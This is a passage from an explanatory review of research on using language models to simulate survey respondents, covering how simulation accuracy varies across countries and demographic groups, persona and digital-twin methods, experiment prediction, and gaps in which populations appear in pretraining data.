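GLM-4-9B was the most accurate of the nine models but the third least equal across countries, with an error about 70% larger in its worst-simulated country than in its best. ChatGLM3-6B was the most equal and had the best combined score for accuracy and equality, but its error in its worst-simulated country was larger than GLM-4-9B's in its own. GLM-4-9B is therefore the better choice of the two for someone who cares most about the worst-served population.

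Model size made little difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 was no more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version, and the largest Qwen model had the highest inequality of all.

Accuracy was higher in Australia, North America and Europe, and lower in the Middle East, including Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. This ranking of countries changed little when Jian and colleagues weighted every question equally instead of every subject area (correlation 0.935). The ranking of models by inequality changed much more (0.567). The study is therefore better evidence about which countries models simulate badly than about which model treats countries most evenly.

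Part of the gap between countries could be sampling noise, since the researchers accepted groups with as few as 11 respondents. On a question with four options, even a perfect simulation would diverge from the answers of 11 people by about 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.005 for 100 people. Egypt, Iraq and Jordan each had about 1,200 respondents, while Australia had 1,807, the United States 2,596 and Canada 4,018, so noise probably makes the Middle Eastern countries look somewhat worse than they are. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the 0.14 gap between GLM-4-9B's best and worst countries, because the researchers kept only kinds of groups found in all 59 countries, and those tend to be large.

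Accuracy was also unequal between countries in a second survey, the ISSP. Jian and colleagues tested the nine models on 270 of its questions in 20 countries, and GLM-4-9B was again the most accurate, at 0.737. Mistral-7B's accuracy varied least between countries, with an index of 0.0308. More than half of these countries are in Europe and none is in Latin America, so the test gives little evidence about the regions where accuracy was lowest.

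The models' age is a more serious limitation. Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test of four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries. All four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at predicting individual answers than a baseline that used only demographics and real people's answers, and more capable models did not close the gap. On the US survey, the best models had at least matched a simple lookup table. The World Values Survey test used only 1,458 simulated answers, about 23 per country, which is too few to show whether the same countries are still simulated least accurately.

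### What the badly simulated countries have in common

Jian and colleagues ranked the countries by accuracy and by several national statistics, then measured how well the rankings agreed. For most models, accuracy was higher in countries with a higher GDP per person, more internet users and a higher innovation index score. For almost all models, it was also higher in countries with better governance ratings, which cover matters such as the rule of law and control of corruption.

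Most models also did better in countries whose cultures score high on individualism and indulgence (how free people feel to enjoy themselves), and worse in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. The populations they simulated better broadly fit the profile researchers often call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

These correlations cannot show which feature affects accuracy, because rich countries also tend to have more internet users, better-rated governments and more individualist cultures. Even if only one of these features mattered, accuracy would correlate with all of them. Jian and colleagues make no causal claim, but they suspect that a shortage of text from poorer countries is a central cause. Further training on text in six other languages raised average accuracy for speakers of all six, though unevenly.

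A population's distance from the model's default answers could by itself produce the same pattern. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) placed a model's answers on a well-known map of cultures, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. When they asked Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. Asking it to answer as the average person from a named country moved its answers towards that country, but not far enough.

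On one survey question that Jian and colleagues examined, more than 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans said they trust their family completely. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% whether the persona was Iraqi or American, which was too low by about 55 points for Iraqis and 20 for Americans.

Jian and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards American opinion. On more than half of the questions, the simulated Iraqi answers were closer to the real American answers than to the real Iraqi ones. But the family question doesn't fit this interpretation very well, because 40% is far below the real figure in both countries. A default answer that matches neither country would also be closer to the American figure, because that figure lies between the default and the Iraqi one.

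Near-unanimous answers like Iraq's also affect the score itself. If a model underestimates support for a proposal by ten percentage points, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.007 where real support is 50% and 0.021 where it is 95%. But if a model puts all its probability on the most common answer, the divergence is only 0.025 where 95% of people give that answer, and 0.311 where half do. Comparisons of accuracy between countries therefore depend partly on how divided each country is and how concentrated the model's answers are.

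Jian and colleagues also tested whether countries with larger differences between their own demographic groups were harder to simulate, and found no consistent relationship. That doesn't settle the matter, because a country where 95% of every group agree and a country where every group is evenly split both have no differences between groups.

### Countries too similar or too different

GLM-4-9B simulated no difference between Iraq and the United States on family trust. Other simulations exaggerate the differences between countries, and the persona prompt can determine whether differences are erased or exaggerated. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on six questions from the World Values Survey, with 300 simulated respondents each for Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also gave the models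 a 50-item personality test for three of the countries.

For each question, Chae and colleagues averaged the countries' distributions of answers and measured each country's divergence from that average. They then divided the divergence in the simulated answers by the divergence in the real ones. A result of 100% means the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do.

| Persona prompt | Simulated divergence as a share of real divergence |
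|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| One-line persona from a public collection, assigned to a country and expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| Many demographic, personality, belief and lifestyle attributes | 14–59% |

These percentages look more extreme than the differences in opinion behind them, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. When Chae and colleagues moved the real data for every country a fifth of the way towards the average, 62% of the divergence remained. By that rule, prompts that named only the country made differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size, while the detailed personas shrank them to between 0.4 and 0.8 times their real size.

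The country-only result may come partly from repetition, because all 300 simulated Kenyans had the same prompt. Near-identical answers can widen the gap between countries, just as taking each person's more probable answer can widen the gap between groups of Americans. The detailed personas have the opposite problem, because Chae and colleagues drew attributes from the same list for every country, which gave the simulated Kenyans and Germans similar personalities and beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of the flattening.

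The usual accuracy measures did not reveal these problems. The detailed personas had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers in six of eight comparisons, but they flattened the countries most in all eight. Chae and colleagues also calculated that giving every country the average answer of all six would produce an error only 9.3% as large as the median error in the actual simulations, so the plain average would have been more accurate than the models, as it would have been for the American groups.

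The ratio of simulated to real divergence doesn't show whether a model has put countries in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues tested for such mistakes by using simulated answers to choose which group of people to target, as a marketing team might. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and would have led to the wrong choice in most cases drawn from the World Values Survey. In up to 41% of those cases, they produced a split between groups that does not exist among real people.

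### Asking in the local language

A model may have learned about Jordan mainly from what foreigners write in English. Asking it questions in Arabic could make its answers more accurate if this makes it draw more on what Arabic speakers write. Jian and colleagues tested this with eight models and 27 countries where Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English is a main language. They used the survey's own translations of the questions and wrote the persona and instructions in the same language.

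One question, for example, asks people to choose between freedom and security. In Jordan 90% of real respondents chose security, while in the United States 70% chose freedom. When Qwen2.5-72B was prompted in English, 100% of its simulated Jordanians chose freedom, a higher share than among real Americans. When it was prompted in Arabic, 79.2% chose security, so the signed group error for freedom fell from 90 points to about 11.

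Jian and colleagues chose this question because Jordanian and American opinion differ sharply on it. The average effects were much smaller. Native-language prompts generally raised accuracy, but they lowered it for both Llama-3 models in Arabic-speaking countries and for the smallest Qwen model in Spanish-speaking ones.

Accuracy did not always become more equal as its average rose. For GLM-4-9B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the gains were fairly even across languages, and inequality between countries fell or stayed about the same. For the other four models, the gains went mostly to particular language groups, whose speakers replaced English speakers as the best simulated. With native-language prompts, the inequality index over the 27 countries was 0.023 for Mistral-7B and 0.104 for Qwen2.5-3B.

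The test covers only widely spoken languages, in which models have plenty of text to learn from, so it doesn't show how well prompts in Amharic or Khmer would work. Language is also an imprecise substitute for country. Jordan and Morocco share Arabic, for example, so a model prompted in Arabic must still have learned how the two countries differ.

### Supplying a population's real answers

Telling the model how the same people answered other questions worked better. For each target question, Jian and colleagues found three related questions in the survey and added the group's real answers to the persona. For young, fairly well-off Ethiopians, for example, they told the model that the respondent was 62.5% likely to call friends "very important" and 100% likely to say the same of religion, then asked how important family was.

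When GLM-4-9B was given related questions, chosen by the words they shared with the target question, its accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768 and its inequality index fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. Accuracy rose from about 0.66 to 0.71 in its worst country and stayed at about 0.80 in its best. Poorer countries gained most. This is a better kind of equality than ChatGLM3-6B achieved without extra information, because it came from simulating the worst-simulated populations more accurately, with almost no loss for the best-simulated one.

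The method also worked on the ISSP, raising average accuracy across the nine models from 0.598 to 0.648 and lowering the average index from 0.040 to 0.024. Not every model benefited. On the World Values Survey, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.642 to 0.607.

The choice of related questions also mattered. In one version, the model first elaborated on the target question, and the researchers used that text to search for related ones. Qwen2.5-7B's inequality index then rose from 0.0446 to 0.0716. The model's assumptions probably influenced which evidence it received. When it simulated Mexicans' trust in people of other nationalities, it at first put most of its probability on "trust somewhat". Answers to questions found through shared words moved it closer to real Mexican opinion, but answers to questions found through its own elaboration moved it back.

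Abels and colleagues also supplied real answers, but person by person. They turned each answer a respondent had given to the questions behind the cultural map into a short description of that person's values. A model then answered new questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its answers to estimate the country's opinion. They tested models from five families, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the United Kingdom and nine places at the edges of the map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan.

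These value personas gave more accurate national averages than country or demographic prompts for most combinations of model and country. The largest improvements came in places such as Ghana, where the other prompts had done badly, so the gap between well and badly simulated countries narrowed substantially. Adding a person's nationality made only a modest difference to the value personas but a large difference to the demographic ones, which suggests that models use nationality partly as a rough guide to values.

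The simulated answers still varied too little. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even. On a rating scale this also tends to pull the average towards the middle, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. If p is the model's probability for an option, r the option's number on the scale and T the temperature, the new probability is proportional to

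p^(1/T) × e^(βr).

They choose β so that the average answer stays the same. Suppose a model is fairly sure that people would choose 4 on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of a temperature of 2, first without the correction and then with β = 0.22.

| Probability of each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 80% | 10% | 3.99 | 0.48 |
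| Temperature 2 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 18.3% | 54.6% | 19.3% | 3.84 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 2, corrected | 1.0% | 3.8% | 15.0% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 3.99 | 0.80 |

This calibration brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to the spread of real answers. It leaves each country's average unchanged, so it cannot correct an average that is wrong. The gains in accuracy came from the value descriptions.

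Both methods depend on recent survey data from the population being simulated. Abels and colleagues also chose each question's temperature using real answers to the other questions. The methods could extend an existing survey to questions it did not include, but they cannot replace a survey in a country that has none. In both cases, the added information and the target questions came from the same survey. Abels and colleagues also point out that models may do well with the cultural framework they used because so many people have written about it.

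### Is country the right unit?

A national score doesn't show differences within a country, where people can disagree more with each other than with people abroad. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. The models were given no persona, so the results describe their default answers, not how well they simulate people.

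Each respondent received a score from 0 to 1 for agreement with each model. Swedes agreed most with the models and Bulgarians least, and their average scores differed by 0.090. No personal trait produced a gap that large. The gap was 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, 0.039 between people with the most and least comfortable household incomes, and 0.010 between women and men. More educated and less religious people also agreed more with the models.

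Countries differ in wealth, education and religion, which could explain the gap between them. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 personal traits. The differences between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

They then tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, and predicted scores about as well as all 15 traits together, or better. Country and traits combined explained between 28% and 43%. On a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. Country therefore seems to matter most for opinions on public issues, which depend more on a country's politics and media.

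The American studies offer little evidence about rural people, but Europeans who live on a farm or in the countryside agreed with the models more than people in any other type of place did. The difference was small, at 0.0145 above the overall average, and may not hold in the United States, but it is a reason not to assume that rural views are always far from a model's default.

The scoring method favors cautious answers, because a model that picks the middle of a 0-to-10 scale can never be more than five points away from anyone's answer. The two models with the highest overall agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, often chose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues concluded that people who give extreme answers explained only part of the differences between groups.

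Simulations can also be more accurate for some groups than others within one country. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied Singapore, which has large Chinese, Malay and Indian populations and several major religions. The researchers asked models to predict the most common answers to 214 World Values Survey questions in groups such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 35 to 44. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time, while seven smaller open-weight models averaged 45.0%.

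In Singapore, among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the open-weight models were least accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44 (38.1%) and most accurate for Chinese people aged 16 to 24 (48.9%). They were generally less accurate for minorities and older people, but accuracy also varied with religion. The models were right 44.0% of the time for Malay Muslims and 44.4% for Chinese Buddhists, who belong to the ethnic majority, but 49.4% for Chinese Protestants. A single score for Singapore, or even for Chinese Singaporeans, would hide these differences.

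Some of these groups are small. The survey included only 41 Malays aged 35 to 44, for example, so a few different responses could change the group's most common answer. Tan and colleagues found no overall relationship between a group's size and how clear its most common answer was, which makes it less likely that noise explains the pattern.

Tan and colleagues then trained the open-weight models on the answers of some groups and tested them on groups with combinations of traits that the training had left out. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, to 62.4%. The relative gap between the best- and worst-simulated groups narrowed when measured by accuracy, but widened when measured by how far wrong answers were from the right ones.

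That second result arises partly because the measure is relative. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the scale, and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. The gap between them shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew relative to the errors, which had all fallen. Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest error both before and after training.

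## Person-by-person tests: digital twins and interview-based agents

Most of the surveys above compare a group's simulated answers with the group's real ones. An individual-level test compares each simulated answer with the real answer of the person being simulated, so it exposes errors that cancel out within a group.

Many of these tests use digital twins, each built from hundreds of one person's own answers. If short persona prompts simulate some groups poorly because they leave out too much about the members, digital twins should simulate those groups better, and the gaps in accuracy between groups should shrink.

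### The digital-twin mega-study

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked participants more than 500 questions over four survey waves and made the answers public as a dataset of the same name. Their own twins did well, with 72% accuracy, or 88% of the participants' consistency with themselves. But they tested the twins on well-known experiments and surveys, which may have been in the language model's training text.

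Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers, and it filled in the same questionnaire as that person.

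Peng and colleagues scored each of a twin's answers by how close it was to the person's own. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.833. This score is not the share of answers the twin got right, and even random answers score well. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

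| Information in the prompt | Closeness score | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' answers were 32% of the way from random answers to a perfect match, compared with 28% for the model without any persona. The difference between the twins and the demographic personas was small enough to be due to chance.

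The extra information improved the correlation between simulated and real answers more than it brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods miss each person by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

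The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from its own human's answer by 0.252 of the scale, from the answer of the model without a persona by 0.175, and from the demographic persona's answer by 0.132. Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers changed its responses little more than giving it 14 demographic facts would have.

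The twins' low accuracy is only partly due to the language model. For outcomes with enough participants, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on the same background answers plus up to 650 people's real answers to the question being predicted. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29, so the background answers contain limited information about these outcomes. The program needed about 180 people's answers to the question to match the twins' correlation, which the twins reached without any. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the highest correlation from any model or setting was 0.232.

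Correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others, and for questions where one answer was clearly more socially acceptable. Both kinds are common among the questions people would ask an AI representative to decide.

### Whose twins were more accurate

To compare groups, Peng and colleagues averaged each participant's closeness score over all outcomes. They then trained a model to predict that average from the participant's demographic traits, and varied one trait at a time while holding the others fixed. This separates, for example, education from income better than comparing plain averages would.

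Predicted closeness was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The main text plots these gaps but does not state their sizes or test their significance. The analysis was also exploratory, so its evidence that twins work better for some people than for others is stronger than its evidence about how much better.

The scoring method may be part of the reason the twins are more accurate for moderates. It favors cautious answers, as in the study by Wightman and colleagues, and twins whose answers vary too little will make larger errors on people with strong views. The other gaps probably also arise partly because some people's answers are further from the model's default answer, since the twins barely improved on a model that knew nothing about the person.

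### Two-hour interviews

Another line of work builds twins from interviews. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, first released in 2024, Park and his co-workers had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. The script started with the person's life story and later covered subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The transcript, about 6,500 words long on average, went into the prompt, and the twin then answered the General Social Survey. The well-known 85% figure comes from this first version and measures the twins' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers.

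Peng and colleagues objected that the data were not public and that readers could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. In a later version of the study, Park's team checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview. They also replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

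In the new version, individual accuracy was 60.4% with demographic personas, 69.4% with interviews, 69.3% with survey answers and 72.8% with both interviews and survey answers. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks. Dividing by that rate, as was done for the 85% figure, gives the interview twins a score of about 87%. But predicting the most common answer for everybody is right 59.3% of the time, which gives a score of 75%. In raw accuracy, demographic personas beat this baseline by about one point and interviews by ten.

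Park's team also measured the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-simulated groups for several traits. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, alongside the corresponding gaps in how often people repeated their own answers.

| Trait | Twins from demographics | Twins from interviews and surveys | People's own repeat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
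| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Rich personal data can therefore make simulation more equal as well as more accurate. But interviews alone reduced the gap by ideology only to 6.9 points, a change that could be chance, while survey answers alone reduced it to 4.5. The gap by race rose from 1.8 points with demographic personas to 3.6 with interviews. Combining interviews and surveys widened the gap by religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Gaps between women and men never exceeded 0.8 points.

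Some of these comparisons rest on very few people. One of the five education groups, people who had not finished high school, was only 2.3% of the participants, or about 24 people. The income groups divide at $10,000 and $25,000, so the interview study cannot show whether twins are better for the rich than for people on middle incomes. For most of the income range, it therefore cannot test the mega-study's finding that participants with higher incomes had better twins.

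Park's team also checked whether the gaps between groups could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels at random. On a personality test and a set of economic games, most of the gaps were no larger than those the shuffling produced.

### Are some groups just less consistent?

The table above shows that differences in people's own consistency do not fully explain the gaps in accuracy. With demographic personas, the accuracy gap was larger than the consistency gap by 2.7 points for ideology and 3.4 points for education.

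With interviews and surveys, the gaps between groups were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. This doesn't show that the remaining inequality comes from the people rather than the model. The difference between the best and worst group doesn't identify the groups, so the least consistent people may not be the worst simulated. Inconsistency should also affect a retest more than a twin's score, for example when everyone has a settled answer to a yes/no question but members of one group give it 90% of the time and members of another 87%.

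| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who repeat their own answer | 82.0% | 77.4% | 4.6 points |
| Accuracy of a twin that always knows the settled answer | 90.0% | 87.0% | 3.0 points |
| Accuracy of a twin that knows it for 80% of people | 74.0% | 72.2% | 1.8 points |

People can make a mistake on either of two occasions in a retest, but on only one when researchers compare their answer with a digital twin's. In this example, a model that represents both groups equally well therefore produces a gap less than half as large as the retest gap. If the model's gap is as large as the retest gap, as it was for ideology in the interview study, the model is probably adding some inequality.

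Peng and colleagues did not correct the scores in the mega-study's group comparison for consistency, so differences in consistency could explain some of the advantage of educated and well-off participants.

### When personal data help

Hundreds of personal answers hardly brought the twins' answers closer to people's own in the mega-study, while interviews and surveys raised accuracy by 12 points in Park's study. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The mega-study asked about new situations, while Park's study used the General Social Survey, which covers some of the same ground as the interviews. About one in ten of the scored questions were answered outright in the interviews, and answers to about four in ten more could be inferred from them. The twins built from surveys were also given the person's answers to the rest of the General Social Survey.

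Park's twins had the same trouble when the task was unfamiliar. In five economic games with real money, the average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographic personas and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

The two studies also calculate correlations differently, and twins have a harder time scoring well by the mega-study's method. The mega-study's 0.197 is a correlation across people. Park's team instead correlated each person's five game choices with the five choices of that person's twin, and got 0.45 for twins built from interviews and surveys. A twin can do well on this measure by giving more in the games where people generally give more. When calculated across people within each game, the correlation between people's choices and their twins' was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own first and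 second choices.

Results from Germany support the idea that twins do best on questions close to their source material. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested twins of 500 people from the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of German households, on 183 held-back questions from the panel. The best closeness score was 0.788, not far above the mega-study's 0.748, but the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the mega-study's. Accuracy rose with the amount of personal data, though the last and least informative quarter of the questions added little. When the researchers used all the data, raw past answers worked better than a written summary of the person.

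Short interviews may be enough. When Park's team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three quarters of the gain over demographic personas. A language model may also be unnecessary when other people's answers to the target question are available. A conventional program that used demographics and survey answers was right 72.6% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the best prompted twins.

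Models can also be trained further on data from real people. Park's team trained an open-weight model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and it reached 75.2%, compared with 62.2% for the same training with demographics alone. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on data from 210 past experiments and reduced the gap in performance between demographic groups by 10.6%, a modest gain that would shrink a 5-point gap to about 4.5 points.

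These methods can improve simulations only of people who take part and supply their data. Park's sample had less than a quarter of the intended share of people without a high school degree, and everyone in it had agreed to a long recorded interview and returned two weeks later.

### Richer personas and political lean

More detail can also make a simulation worse. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive results. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, one of the lab's papers, *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that bias grows as researchers add more description written by a language model. A model that invents a person's hobbies and hopes may bring its default opinions into every persona.

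Details that come from the person seem to have a different effect. Park's team examined 92 survey questions on which liberals and conservatives tend to disagree. The average answer was off by a tiny amount in both conditions, too liberal by 0.03 standard deviations with demographic personas and too conservative by 0.01 with interviews and surveys.

The average lean can be near zero even when simulated liberals are too liberal and simulated conservatives too conservative. The same data show some sign of this. The average correlation between a person's ideology and their other attitudes was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 with demographic personas and 0.38 with interviews and surveys. The richer data removed about 60% of the exaggeration and raised the spread retained from 0.70 to 0.87.

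In the mega-study, the twins' views still shifted away from those of the people they modeled on some issues, even though the twins were built from real data about those people. The twins were more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare, more in favor of regulating fees and surcharges, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Peng and colleagues describe this pattern as both "pro-human" and "pro-technology", which does not fit neatly on a left-right scale.

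### Predicting experiments

The best-known success of simulated respondents is in a different task, predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which researchers showed people different messages or scenarios and measured how much the answers changed. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

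This is strong evidence that simulated samples can be useful even when their members are poor copies of individuals. It is much weaker evidence that the samples represent groups accurately, because an effect is a difference between two conditions, so a constant error cancels out. Suppose a message raises a group's real support from 40% to 45%, and the simulation predicts a rise from 60% to 65%. The simulation predicts the effect exactly but overstates the group's support by 20 points in both conditions.

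The correlation of 0.85 also describes effects in whole samples, where errors about how different groups react can cancel out. Park's team say predictions of effects within small subgroups need further evaluation.

Predicted effects can also be the wrong size even when they correlate highly with the real ones. In the five experiments that Park's participants took part in, twins with interviews and surveys predicted effects that correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times too large.

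### Matching people or only totals

Two 2026 studies examine how a simulated sample can get the totals roughly right while misrepresenting the individuals in it. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a profile of each person, including their country and personal values, and asked 15 attitude questions. They also used the real data to estimate how a typical person with each profile would answer.

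| Correlation | With the typical answer for the profile | With the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The models' answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's answers were. If Gemini's answers contained no information about a person beyond the typical answer for their profile, they should correlate with that person's answers at about 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.28. For GPT-5-mini, the expected correlation was 0.24 and the actual one was 0.26. Almost everything the models got right about a person would therefore be expected of anyone with the same profile. Asking the models again did not restore the missing individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people with the same profile.

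The profile also influenced the simulated answers too strongly. It accounted for 19% of the variation in real answers but, on the same scale, produced variation of 62% with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. The simulated differences between profiles were therefore typically about 1.8 and 1.6 times their real size, based on the square roots of the ratios between these percentages.

This is the opposite of the flattening that Wang and colleagues found among Americans, and the content of the personas may explain the difference. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in real people's answers. A model that relies heavily on stated values can exaggerate differences between people with different values, but still understate differences between religious or ethnic groups if group labels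 have little effect on its answers.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared people's whole sets of answers. Suppose half of a population supports both a tax and the service it pays for, and the other half opposes both. A simulation in which half the people want only the tax and half want only the service would get both totals right, but no simulated person would have the same pair of views as anyone in the population.

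Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from each of two US surveys and simulated 100 people for each demographic group. For each real member of a group, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers. They took the distance that only the worst-matched 5% of real people exceeded, then divided it by the same measure calculated between real people. A result of 1 means the simulated sample covers the group as well as another real sample would.

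| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey, US sample | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the group's real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The same, with real links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately and ignores connections between answers, though that method has the advantage of knowing the group's real totals. Correcting the models' totals question by question improved their results on the World Values Survey to between 1.13 and 1.15. That was slightly better than drawing each answer separately, but still much worse than the method that keeps the links between questions.

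The people simulated by Llama-3.3-70B clustered around typical members of their group, while several other models produced some people on the election survey who were unlike any real respondent. Both failures do the most harm to group members with an unusual combination of views, such as a religious conservative who supports a wealth tax. Correct totals are enough for a vote on a single proposal, but if AI representatives bargain over several proposals at once, the result also depends on which views the same person holds. A simulation that gets those combinations wrong could lead to compromises that few real people would accept.

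## Training data: who is written about, and who writes

A common explanation for why models simulate some groups less accurately starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some groups write less of the text that developers collect from the web, and developers' filters then discard some groups' writing more often than others'. Outsiders wrote much of what remains about those groups. When prompted to take on the persona of a member, the model has little to draw on except the outsiders' account or its default answer.

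If a model gives everyone its default answer, the difference between a group and other people disappears. If it instead repeats what outsiders believe about the group, it exaggerates that difference when they overestimate it and reverses it when they get its direction wrong.

The pretraining explanation can therefore account for differences between groups that are flattened, exaggerated or reversed, so it is hard to refute with survey results alone. The best evidence comes from studying the training text and from changing it.

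### How much text each population writes

Much of the text used in pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training corpus built from the archive, reports that a program confidently identified about 40% of the documents as English. The remaining 60% were in other languages or could not be confidently identified as English.

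It is hard to tell from a page's language where its author lives. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. They used clues in the web address, such as a country ending, and found a region for 25.6%. They linked 1.33 billion English documents to the United Kingdom, 3.0 million Bosnian ones to Bosnia and Herzegovina, and 546 documents in Chichewa, a language with millions of speakers, to Malawi. The United Kingdom probably came first because so many American sites use .com addresses, which don't indicate a country.

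These labels are rough. Even where the method was most confident, the region it assigned matched the one declared in the page's code in only 41% of cases, and the server's location in 22%. Many documents can also come from very few sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and region in detail, and in 34% of them a single website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, one website supplied every document, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated pages.

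Governments also write some of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the two FineWeb corpora. A model that has learned about a country from its state broadcaster has learned from insiders, but it may not have learned what most people there think.

Other audits find large gaps between regions. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%. According to *Alignment Debt* (2025), North America and Western Europe account for a large share of Wikipedia's articles about places, while much of Africa has few.

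In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many but not all Black Americans use. It made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2 (a lightly filtered corpus), 0.07% in the widely used C4, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu (which keeps only educational text).

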